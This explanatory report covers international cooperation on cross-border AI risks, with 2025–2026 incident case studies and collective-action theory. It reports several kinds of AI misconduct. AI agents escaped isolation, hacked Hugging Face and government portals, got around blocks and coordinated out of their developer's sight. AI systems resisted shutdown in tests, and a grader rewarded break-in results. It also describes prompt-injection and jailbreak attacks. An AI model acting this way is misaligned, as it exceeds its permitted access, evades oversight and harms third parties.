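# Bilateral and multilateral cooperation on AI risks that cross borders

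## Which AI risks cross borders, and what would cooperation on them mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now reaches people in nearly every country, but companies in only a few countries build the most capable systems. More than a billion people talk to a conversational AI system each week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Many of them use a product whose maker is under a foreign government's jurisdiction. If the product harms them, their own government may have no power over the maker, and the government that does may have little reason to act. Cooperation between states on AI risk is largely an attempt to solve this problem.

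A transnational AI risk is a possible harm from AI whose source, victims and remedy are not all in the same country. The source includes both where the system was built and where it runs. The remedy lies with whoever can stop the harm, repair it or compensate for it, whether a regulator, a court, a police force or the company itself. If all three are in one country, the risk is domestic, however severe.

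People tend to forget that cross-border AI harms also need a remedy. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of who should pay for AI damage across borders, Tran (2026) gives the small example of an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely tied him to a bribery scandal. He never sued, but if he had, the lawyers would have had to argue about which country's courts and law applied before they could address the falsehood. At the other extreme, Tran places disasters that no single state could regulate or repair.

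### How harm gets across

People usually reach AI models in other countries by logging in, since many of the leading models run on their developers' own servers and take requests over the internet. A fraud gang in one country could pay for a chatbot hosted in a second and use it to send pensioners in a third thousands of messages a day in their own dialect. The police where the pensioners live can do nothing about the account, but the developer can see the traffic and shut the gang out. The UN panel considers developers best able to limit misuse when they release models this way, but still considers that ability insufficient.

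That control disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. A lone attacker could train one a little more until it stopped refusing dangerous requests, then ask it for help with a toxin. The developer would not know, and could not recall the copy even if it found out. Governments still have good reasons to like open weights, because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign company can cut off the service. But one firm's decision to release a model then affects how exposed every country is. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

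An AI agent, a system that plans and acts for itself with software tools, can cause harm abroad even if nobody intends it. For example, a firm in Canada might have an agent maintain code that other people's programs depend on. If the agent makes a mistake, hospitals in a dozen countries could install the faulty version by the next morning. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, covers both such errors and deliberate hijacking. In research that the UN panel cites, attackers hid instructions in the documentation and code that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. International law arguably requires a state to take care over the agents that people develop and deploy on its territory, but a state is usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen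 what the agent did.

If a small group used an AI model's advice to make a dangerous virus and released it in one city, air travel would spread it to other countries, even if the model had never run there. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts published by the Brookings Institution, Chan describes biological weapons as a particular worry, partly because AI tools might help with dispersing an agent, which is normally a key bottleneck. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, writes that AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. Part of the remedy therefore lies outside AI policy, with laboratories and the firms that sell synthetic DNA.

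An AI system can also contribute to cross-border harm without leaving its own country, by leading one state to misread another. For example, one state's automated warning system might mistake a neighbor's exercise for preparations to strike. With only minutes to decide, commanders put their missiles on alert, and the neighbor sees this and does the same, although nobody has attacked. Tran counts miscalculation in AI-assisted nuclear command among the events that would demand an immediate joint response, and Chan describes a worse case in which a third party attacks one country and makes the attack look like another country's. It helps if each government can reach the other quickly and be believed, which neither can arrange alone.

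AI risks also cross borders through things that countries share, such as markets and software. Banks in New York, Frankfurt and Tokyo might run trading systems built on the same model, and one forged news report could make them all sell in the same minute. MacCarthy and Schonander cite S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the worldwide effect of a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing to that of the COVID pandemic. Shared software also spreads weaknesses across borders. In 2026 a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing tool that programmers use worldwide. An attacker who found the flaw first could have chosen among targets in many countries.

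### Who or what causes it

Governments care at least as much about who caused a harm as about how it crossed borders, because that determines whom they would have to restrain. Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Any government can condemn misuse by non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups or lone attackers, without giving up much itself. Hostile use by a state is harder to limit, because the limits would apply to the government whose own spies or soldiers benefit from having none.

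In an accident, an AI system fails or somebody uses it badly without meaning harm, and the operators can switch it off once they notice. Loss of control is worse, because the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. The UN panel reports laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. An accident or a loss of control can follow any of the routes above, including the military one.

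The line between state and non-state misuse is hard to draw. Investigators struggle to trace attackers online, and a security service can hire a gang, shelter one or simply ignore what it does. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of warning criteria to ten AI incidents, including an influence campaign with funding from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Whether everyone who worked on such a campaign counts as a state actor depends on the definition. Qi argues more broadly that models, datasets, engineers and cloud services move between public and private hands, so companies and even individual developers can be hard to classify as either. A government that had promised to act only against non-state misuse could disown an operation it had quietly encouraged, and its partner would struggle to prove otherwise.

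### Harms that need no treaty

Many serious AI harms stay within one country. If a bank uses a biased lending model on local customers, the country's own courts can deal with it. If schoolchildren make fake sexual images of a classmate, the school, the police and the national parliament have most of the powers they need. Job losses may be the clearest case. The UN panel cites American data in which employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data with almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. If so, each country's lawmakers can provide much of the remedy themselves.

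The same kind of harm can be domestic in one case and cross borders in another, though. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection systems that developers trained on patients in rich countries and that misdiagnose people across the developing world. This is also bias, but the hospital using the system did not build it and may be unable to fix it.

A harm can also occur in every country without crossing from one to another. Gomez and colleagues encountered this with chatbots and mental health. By OpenAI's figures, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm always meets a cross-border test, so the test can't serve as an alarm, and the researchers suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead. The case for a new treaty is also weak, because a government can usually order a company that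 sells to its citizens to change the product, though a small country has less leverage than a large one. The existing human rights covenants already oblige states to protect people at home from this sort of damage.

The criteria work better for single events. Gomez and colleagues ask whether containing the incident requires other countries' help, and whether permanent damage in one place has effects elsewhere. Under their criteria, three things trigger an international alert before anyone is harmed: an AI system that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

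Handling every AI risk internationally would have drawbacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules, and can mean long negotiations between governments that want different things. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* offers four reasons that can outweigh such drawbacks: harm that spills over borders, regulatory arbitrage (firms moving to whichever country has the loosest rules), governments' uneven capacity to govern AI, and incompatible national standards. Only the first concerns harm that itself crosses a border, so states may sometimes want to cooperate on problems that look domestic.

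### Forms and degrees of cooperation

Bilateral cooperation is between two states. Minilateral cooperation is among a small, chosen group, such as the rich democracies of the G7, which have a code of conduct for AI developers. Multilateral cooperation is open to many or all states under common rules, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The number of states that need to cooperate depends largely on how the risk crosses borders. A misread warning screen involves two governments, and a direct line between them may be enough. Online fraud involves the police of every country where the gang operates or finds victims, and a pathogen concerns all states. For fraud, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. For runaway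 AI, it draws on the biological and chemical weapons treaties and their transparency reviews. For a market crash, Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, through which the major economies' financial authorities already coordinate.

Diplomats also distinguish Track 1 talks, which are official and between governments, from Track 2 talks, which are unofficial and between experts, often including former officials. Track 2 participants can propose ideas without committing anyone to them. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping lay the groundwork for the official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they were arguing for more dialogue, and nobody knows whether the governments would have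 met without it.

Cooperation can take three forms, in increasing order of commitment. Talks commit participants only to attending. With a voluntary commitment, a state or company announces what it will do and damages its reputation if it does not. The UN's norms for how states should behave online are voluntary commitments. Binding rules, usually in a treaty, create a legal duty.

Binding treaties are not always the most reliable form of cooperation. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members, but as Michael O'Hanlon points out in the Brookings essays, states have never agreed on a way to verify that members comply. International law also has no central enforcer, and political divisions often paralyze the UN Security Council. A modest commitment that both sides can verify might well be worth more than an ambitious one without verification. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*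 (2026), countries can coordinate while keeping different national laws, but they need to attend to the gaps that open up when people develop, deploy and use a system in different countries.

### Why two countries dominate the subject

Discussion of these risks and of cooperation on them keeps returning to the United States and China, mostly because the two countries have such a large share of AI models and computing power. By the UN panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for nearly nine in ten. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%.

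*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, offers a newer estimate using a different method, based on customs and production records. It suggests that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure is probably less reliable because smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025.

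China trails the United States by less in models than in chips. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that by July Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Opus 4.8 had been the flagship of the American company Anthropic until June. Such rankings are a poor guide to how much a model could help an attacker. Still, Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights that month, which would let anyone with the necessary hardware run a model close to the frontier.

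Private firms made 91% of the notable models of 2025, so neither government owns most of what it would be bargaining over. An agreement that covered hardware would also involve more than two governments from the start, because the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips.

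## What harms have already crossed borders?

Most of the serious cross-border incidents on record involved an American model, which is unsurprising because American companies build the best ones. Spies, propagandists and criminals caused some of these incidents. But in those that most alarmed governments in 2026, nobody intended harm. Agents that an American company was training and testing broke into other organizations' computers without the company's knowledge.

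### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI relaxed the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack, and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got online anyway, compromised parts of OpenAI's research network, and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers around the world use to publish and download AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable model kept for internal research, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the models were acting against the goals of their assigned tasks.

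The break-in at Hugging Face first appeared to involve one or two AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later counted roughly 700 that had attacked the company directly over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, as they tried to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

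Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise, and the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that the attacking agents were its own.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face as early as May 13 and used them to probe its servers. The Straits Times article *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported his argument that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. The researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that the May probing succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had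 already disclosed the May 13 event, but it has also conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

This was legally close to a domestic matter. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face, though its founders are French, is based in New York, so American courts could have handled nearly all of it. The potential harm was more international, since an intruder who tampered with a popular model on the site could reach users in most countries. Borders matter even more for what OpenAI found when it reviewed its records.

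### Agents on government websites

One of those records concerned Australia. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, where it read internal files and retrieved non-public statistics. The portal holds only aggregated figures, with no individual claims or medical histories, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more worried about how the agent got in. According to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said the site kept blocking the agent, which "found a way around those blocks".

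OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not write to Australia until September 10. It sent the email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute took nine days to hear about it.

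Albanese was right to complain about OpenAI, but Australia also handled the breach badly. Its systems had missed the intrusion in June, and its agency treated the email as routine. The government ordered an urgent review by a task force and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese took his protest over the cross-border breach directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that conversation was the channel that worked.

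The protest may have had some effect. At the end of September OpenAI learned that an agent had also got into a New South Wales parks service web application and reached non-public fire statistics. This time it spent 48 hours on a review and told the Signals Directorate on October 1, as Cybernews reported in *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*. Marles had earlier described the agents' dealings with the health institute as entirely normal, but according to the same article, the broadcaster ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had tried different tactics there over almost a week.

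OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board, posting about 1,800 times. OpenAI acknowledged this on September 5, after a Reuters investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

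*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crude, unsuccessful attempt by AI agents to hack Library and Archives Canada. It also describes a similar failed attempt against the US Department of Education and extensive, aggressive probing of other American agencies. Some of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive, whose page-saving feature agents had used to send requests and collect data. Cable, Chiu and colleagues found no case in these datasets in which an agent reached anything non-public. Transluce, the research lab that published the work, cautioned that it could not clearly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

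By mid-October OpenAI's public incident page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes one in which an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government site after the site had blocked it. The summary does not name the country. The AI model grading that test marked some of the resulting answers correct and did not consistently flag the break-in. That is worrying because a model rewarded in training for answers it obtained this way may learn to do it again. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

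These cases come close to loss of control. OpenAI could have switched off any of the agents immediately if it had known what they were doing, but it usually found out weeks or months later, often from outsiders. Altman still considers the Hugging Face incident the most severe, according to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*, and he is probably right. Nobody has reported lasting damage in any of the government cases. The best reason for alarm is that for most of a summer, a frontier company did not know where its agents had been.

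Governments have mostly responded by asking for earlier warning. On October 13, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's national security minister, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the large AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised to alert affected agencies in Singapore as soon as the company was confident that something had happened. He set no deadline, as The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The promise is weak without one, because OpenAI took four weeks to write after identifying the Medicare breach in August.

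Lehane did have a fair point about why firms want common rules. Some governments want a thorough analysis before anyone contacts them, while others want to know at once, even if the facts are incomplete. A firm whose agents interact with systems in a dozen countries could face different expectations in each. OpenAI says it would support reporting standards through legislation, and eventually international ones. As of mid-October, it was still working out a reporting protocol with Australia. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September links only those two governments, so it would not have helped Australia.

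### Espionage with Claude, and with tools nobody can switch off

The espionage case is more familiar because a government was allegedly behind it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got Anthropic's model, Claude, to help by telling it that it was doing defensive security work for a legitimate firm.

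The hackers targeted about 30 organizations around the world, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. That percentage is Anthropic's estimate, and outsiders had little published evidence for checking it or the attribution. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the hackers had to check its claims. Still, a few people had run a campaign that would normally need a large team.

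Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims it had identified and passed information to the authorities. It could do this because the hackers were logging in to a service that an American firm ran and monitored. But cutting off their access to Claude could not stop them from hacking, and the American authorities had no Chinese partner who would pursue them. Beijing routinely denies accusations of this kind.

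In December 2026, American officials told The New York Times that hackers with links to China were suspected of using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that automates stages of a break-in, against systems of the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet by early November, and the FBI warned that in some attacks the intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours. Because anyone can run ARTEX, no provider can end the campaign by closing an account.

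The attribution is also less certain. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's November 13 alert did not connect ARTEX to the government breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used the tool against hundreds of organizations, but this does not establish that the group attacked the agencies. China denies involvement. Asked about Chinese espionage, President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." A government that considers spying normal and thinks it is better at it than its rival has little reason to agree to stop, whatever tools the spies use.

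### Influence operations from Russia and Iran

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, from the cybersecurity news site The Record, 2026). The Russian operators set up a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate documents, which they passed off as leaks. Some of the resulting stories spread so widely that officials issued denials.

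The Iranian campaign relied on seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also had ChatGPT write social media comments, but few people seem to have noticed them. In both campaigns, the most effective techniques were old ones, a respectable-looking institute and a byline that editors trusted. AI made the writing cheaper and perhaps more fluent in foreign languages, but the public account doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

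The Russian case involved at least three jurisdictions. An American company could cut off access to the chatbot, a Latin American government could investigate the front, and only Russia could stop the operators. The operators could also switch to a different model the next day. This is safety arbitrage, in which a malicious user goes to whichever country's AI system has the weakest safeguards. The ban therefore helped only to the extent that other providers were also watching, and no rule requires them to.

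### Fraud from the scam centers of Southeast Asia

Fraud has caused by far the largest financial losses of the harms covered here. Large compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos house workers who run romance scams, fake investment schemes and similar cons on people abroad. Many of these workers are trafficking victims. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2025) estimated in *Inflection Point* that hundreds of such centers make just under $40 billion a year in profit. Interpol reported in June 2025 that traffickers had brought people from 66 countries into scam centers, with about three quarters of the victims taken to Southeast Asia. The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams from the region in 2024.

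It is hard to say how much of this harm is due to AI, since the gangs were making billions before chatbots were any good. Interpol has found them using AI to write convincing job advertisements, which lure the workers, and to generate faces and profiles for romance scams and sextortion. In an earlier report, from October 2024, UNODC recorded a rise of more than 600% in mentions of deepfakes in the criminal marketplaces and channels it was monitoring. That shows a busy trade in the tools but gives little indication of how much extra money they bring in. Neither agency has a figure for the share of losses that AI made possible.

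AI may help these gangs most by letting a worker who speaks only Burmese hold a plausible conversation in German, and by letting one person keep many such conversations going. The gangs can therefore reach victims in more countries, which means more police forces would have to cooperate to follow a single case.

Police and governments have cooperated against these gangs, at least in bursts. In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet connections to compounds across its border with Myanmar, under pressure from China, which had many citizens among the victims and workers. Militias in the area then released about 7,000 people. This depended on Thailand's control of the power lines, not on an agreement about AI. Some of those militias had been protecting the compounds, and gangs that lose one site tend to open another.

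### Biological weapons: tests in place of incidents

No one has publicly documented an attack in which AI gave real help toward a biological weapon. Because the possible harm is so large, governments and developers rely on tests of what models can do and what they refuse to do. Kimi K2.5's refusals of bioweapons requests are weaker than those of American models, which matches an earlier finding by CAISI. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China on AI, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an artifact of that choice.

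Refusal tests have a more basic limitation for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. A version of Kimi K2.5 that refused every request in the test would be safer against casual or impulsive misuse, but only slightly safer against a determined group. High refusal rates don't guarantee that closed models are safe either, since GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals with a false cover story.

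A refusal score also does not measure whether the answer would have helped. Tests of ability try to measure that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This caution seems right for a danger of this size, but the test results do not establish that any novice could succeed.

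The best evidence on that point comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone while attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but that could also be due to chance.

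That result is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026, and it does not cover a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, which may be the more dangerous case. Even perfect tests would not measure how many people want to carry out an attack or what materials they can get. The lack of a known attack is some comfort, but a group that tried and failed might never be noticed.

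### How many cases are misuse by non-state actors?

Official talks between the United States and China began with misuse by non-state actors. Of the seven cases here, only the scam centers fairly clearly fit that description, though the militias that protect some compounds have ties to Myanmar's army. The espionage campaign involved state actors if Anthropic's attribution is right, as did the ARTEX break-ins if the American officials are right.

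Whether the influence campaigns count as the work of states or of non-state actors depends on who was paying. Russia's best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency, was on paper a private company. OpenAI's agents are hard to classify for a different reason. OpenAI is literally a non-state actor, but nobody there meant the agents to break into anything, so an agreement against misuse would not cover what the agents did.

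The count of one in seven probably understates this category's importance, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish. AI companies write reports about spies, but not about each of a gang's thousands of fraudulent conversations. Fraud also caused greater financial losses than the other six cases, and the worst harm feared from non-state actors, a biological attack, has not happened. There is a good case for starting with this category, but an agreement limited to it would not have covered any of the incidents that set off diplomatic protests in 2026.

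| Case | Who acted | Countries involved | Misuse by non-state actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam centers | Criminal gangs, some with militia protection | Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos; victims worldwide | Yes |
| Russian influence campaign, 2026 | Russian operators | Russia, a front in Latin America, American model | Only if independent of the state |
| Iranian influence campaign, 2026 | Iranian operators | Iran, outlets abroad, American model | Only if independent of the state |
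| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | China, about 30 targets worldwide, American model | No |
| ARTEX break-ins, 2026 | Suspected China-linked hackers; China denies it | China, United States | No, if the suspicion is right |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents, against its wishes | United States; site users worldwide | No, nobody intended harm |
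| Government sites and German wiki, 2026 | Mostly OpenAI's agents, against its wishes | United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, Portugal | No, nobody intended harm |

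## How many countries must take part for an agreement to work?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers that matter, because the two countries dominate AI development. It could still remove very little of the danger, because although two careful countries are enough for some risks, one careless country can undo everyone else's work on others. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the theory behind this between the 1960s and the 1990s, while studying lobbies, alliances, whaling and the ozone layer.

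Economists call safety from a shared risk a public good because, once it exists, nobody can stop others from benefiting from it. If police in one country catch a group that is using AI to design a virus, people everywhere are safer, including in countries that spent nothing on the investigation. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride by letting others pay.

### Why small groups do better

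*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains when free riding stops a group from acting at all. A member will provide the shared good alone if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the whole cost. Suppose a center for tracking AI-assisted attacks would cost 10 and be worth 40 in total to ten countries (the numbers in this and all later examples are invented). If one large country gets 30% of the benefit, the center is worth 12 to it, so it will build the center alone. If the ten benefit equally, the center is worth only 4 to each, so at least three would have to split the cost, and every country would rather that three others did.

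In a group of moderate size, members can see who has stopped contributing and may stop too, so a member who free rides risks losing the others' contributions. Olson thought nobody could say in general how such groups would turn out. In a very large group, one missing contribution makes no visible difference, and he expected members to contribute only if they were coerced or offered a separate reward. Large groups are also harder to organize.

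A country that acts alone will still do too little. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost 5 and be worth 10 to the ten countries together. The large country's 30% share is worth only 3, so it won't pay for the safeguard. The smaller countries already benefit from the first center for free and have even less reason to pay for more. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The same may be happening with AI testing. When the US government publishes its tests of a Chinese model, every other government can read them for free.

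Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenge Olson's rule that larger groups do worse. They modeled groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If doubling a member's effort makes it at least four times as burdensome, larger groups are more effective, even when members have to divide the prize, because the same total effort is less burdensome when more people share it. For example, if the burden is the square of the effort, one member making ten units of effort bears a burden of 100, while ten members making one unit each bear 10 in total. But these groups compete with each other, while countries that face a common danger have no opposing lobby, so I would treat the result as a limit on Olson's rule, not a replacement for it.

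### When the least guarded model sets the risk

Olson's arithmetic works best when individual contributions add to a total. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends instead on the least careful participant. If each resident of an island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is what each person contributes and X is what everyone gets. Nobody gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor, so with two people, the less willing one sets the level and the other matches it.

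The risk of AI misuse often depends on the country with the weakest safeguards, because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose three countries each have one capable model, and the chance that the model gives an attacker dangerous help is 0.20 in the first country, 0.30 in the second and 0.25 in the third. Attackers who know this use the second model, so the risk is 0.30. If the first two countries agree on strict safeguards that lower the chance to 0.05 for their models, attackers switch to the third model, and the risk falls only to 0.25. The first country's safeguards make no difference, because the second country's alone would have lowered the risk by the same amount.

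Two countries are enough, however, if the third model is too weak to help anyone do much damage, because attackers then have to choose between two models at 0.05. Whether a two-power agreement works therefore depends largely on how far behind the other countries are. If the third country is a year behind, the agreement keeps risk low for roughly a year, until the third model can do whatever made the first two dangerous. If its developer publishes the weights, no later agreement can recall them.

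The example assumes that attackers know which model is least guarded. If they instead try all three, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one model helps is 1 − (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75) = 0.58 before the agreement and 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.75) = 0.32 after it. The two-country agreement then removes almost half of the risk, compared with a sixth in the first calculation. Independence is a generous assumption, because a trick that works on one model often works on another. Still, "the weakest link" is only an approximation, and it may be too pessimistic about partial agreements.

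A great advantage of weakest-link problems, where the lowest contribution sets the total, is that a country that does too little immediately endangers itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be lowest in these problems for this reason, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But their players moved one after another, while governments often have to decide without knowing what others have done. If each government expects the others to be careless, spending on care is a waste of money, and all of them can get stuck doing too little.

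Political scientists call this situation a Stag Hunt, one of the games Oye (1985) describes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Hunters surround a stag, and if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will stay in place only if he trusts the others to stay. Countries in this situation mostly need reassurance that the others will cooperate, and a few countries may be able to provide it. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) modeled parties whose risks depend on each other's precautions, and worked out the smallest coalition that could lead all the others to take precautions too.

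I am less sure that this good news carries over to AI. In the weakest-link model, everybody suffers equally when the lowest wall fails. But attackers who exploit a country's badly guarded model may strike elsewhere, and that country may be earning money from the model. Safer countries might then have to pay for its safeguards, which could be cheaper for them than tightening their own further.

Attackers also have an advantage because only one of them needs to succeed. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defending group is only as strong as its weakest member and the attacking group is as strong as its best. If all the attackers value the prize equally, only one of them makes any effort. Deterring most would-be attackers therefore helps less than one might hope if a capable one remains.

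### When every country's effort counts

Other risks add up across countries. Suppose two countries cause 80 of every 100 incidents, and both halve theirs. The total falls from 100 to 60, even if no other country acts. If all the other countries then halved theirs too, that would remove only 10 more. A two-country agreement is clearly worth having in this case, and adding members brings diminishing returns.

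The 40% reduction holds only if the harmful activity doesn't move. If half of the 40 incidents that the two countries prevent reappear elsewhere, the total is 80, a reduction of only 20%. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes a similar effect in environmental treaties, called trade leakage, in which some countries cut their output of a harmful product and production shifts to countries outside the treaty. With enough leakage, a risk that seemed to depend on the sum of countries' efforts starts to depend on the weakest link.

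Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, distinguishes agreements that depend on how many take part from those that depend on how many stay out. Whalers can build a lighthouse if enough of them agree to share the cost. But an agreement to save the whales can fail if too many whalers stay outside it, because their unrestrained whaling makes restraint pointless for everyone else. Negotiators on AI should probably work out which kind of problem they face before they judge an agreement by its number of signatories.

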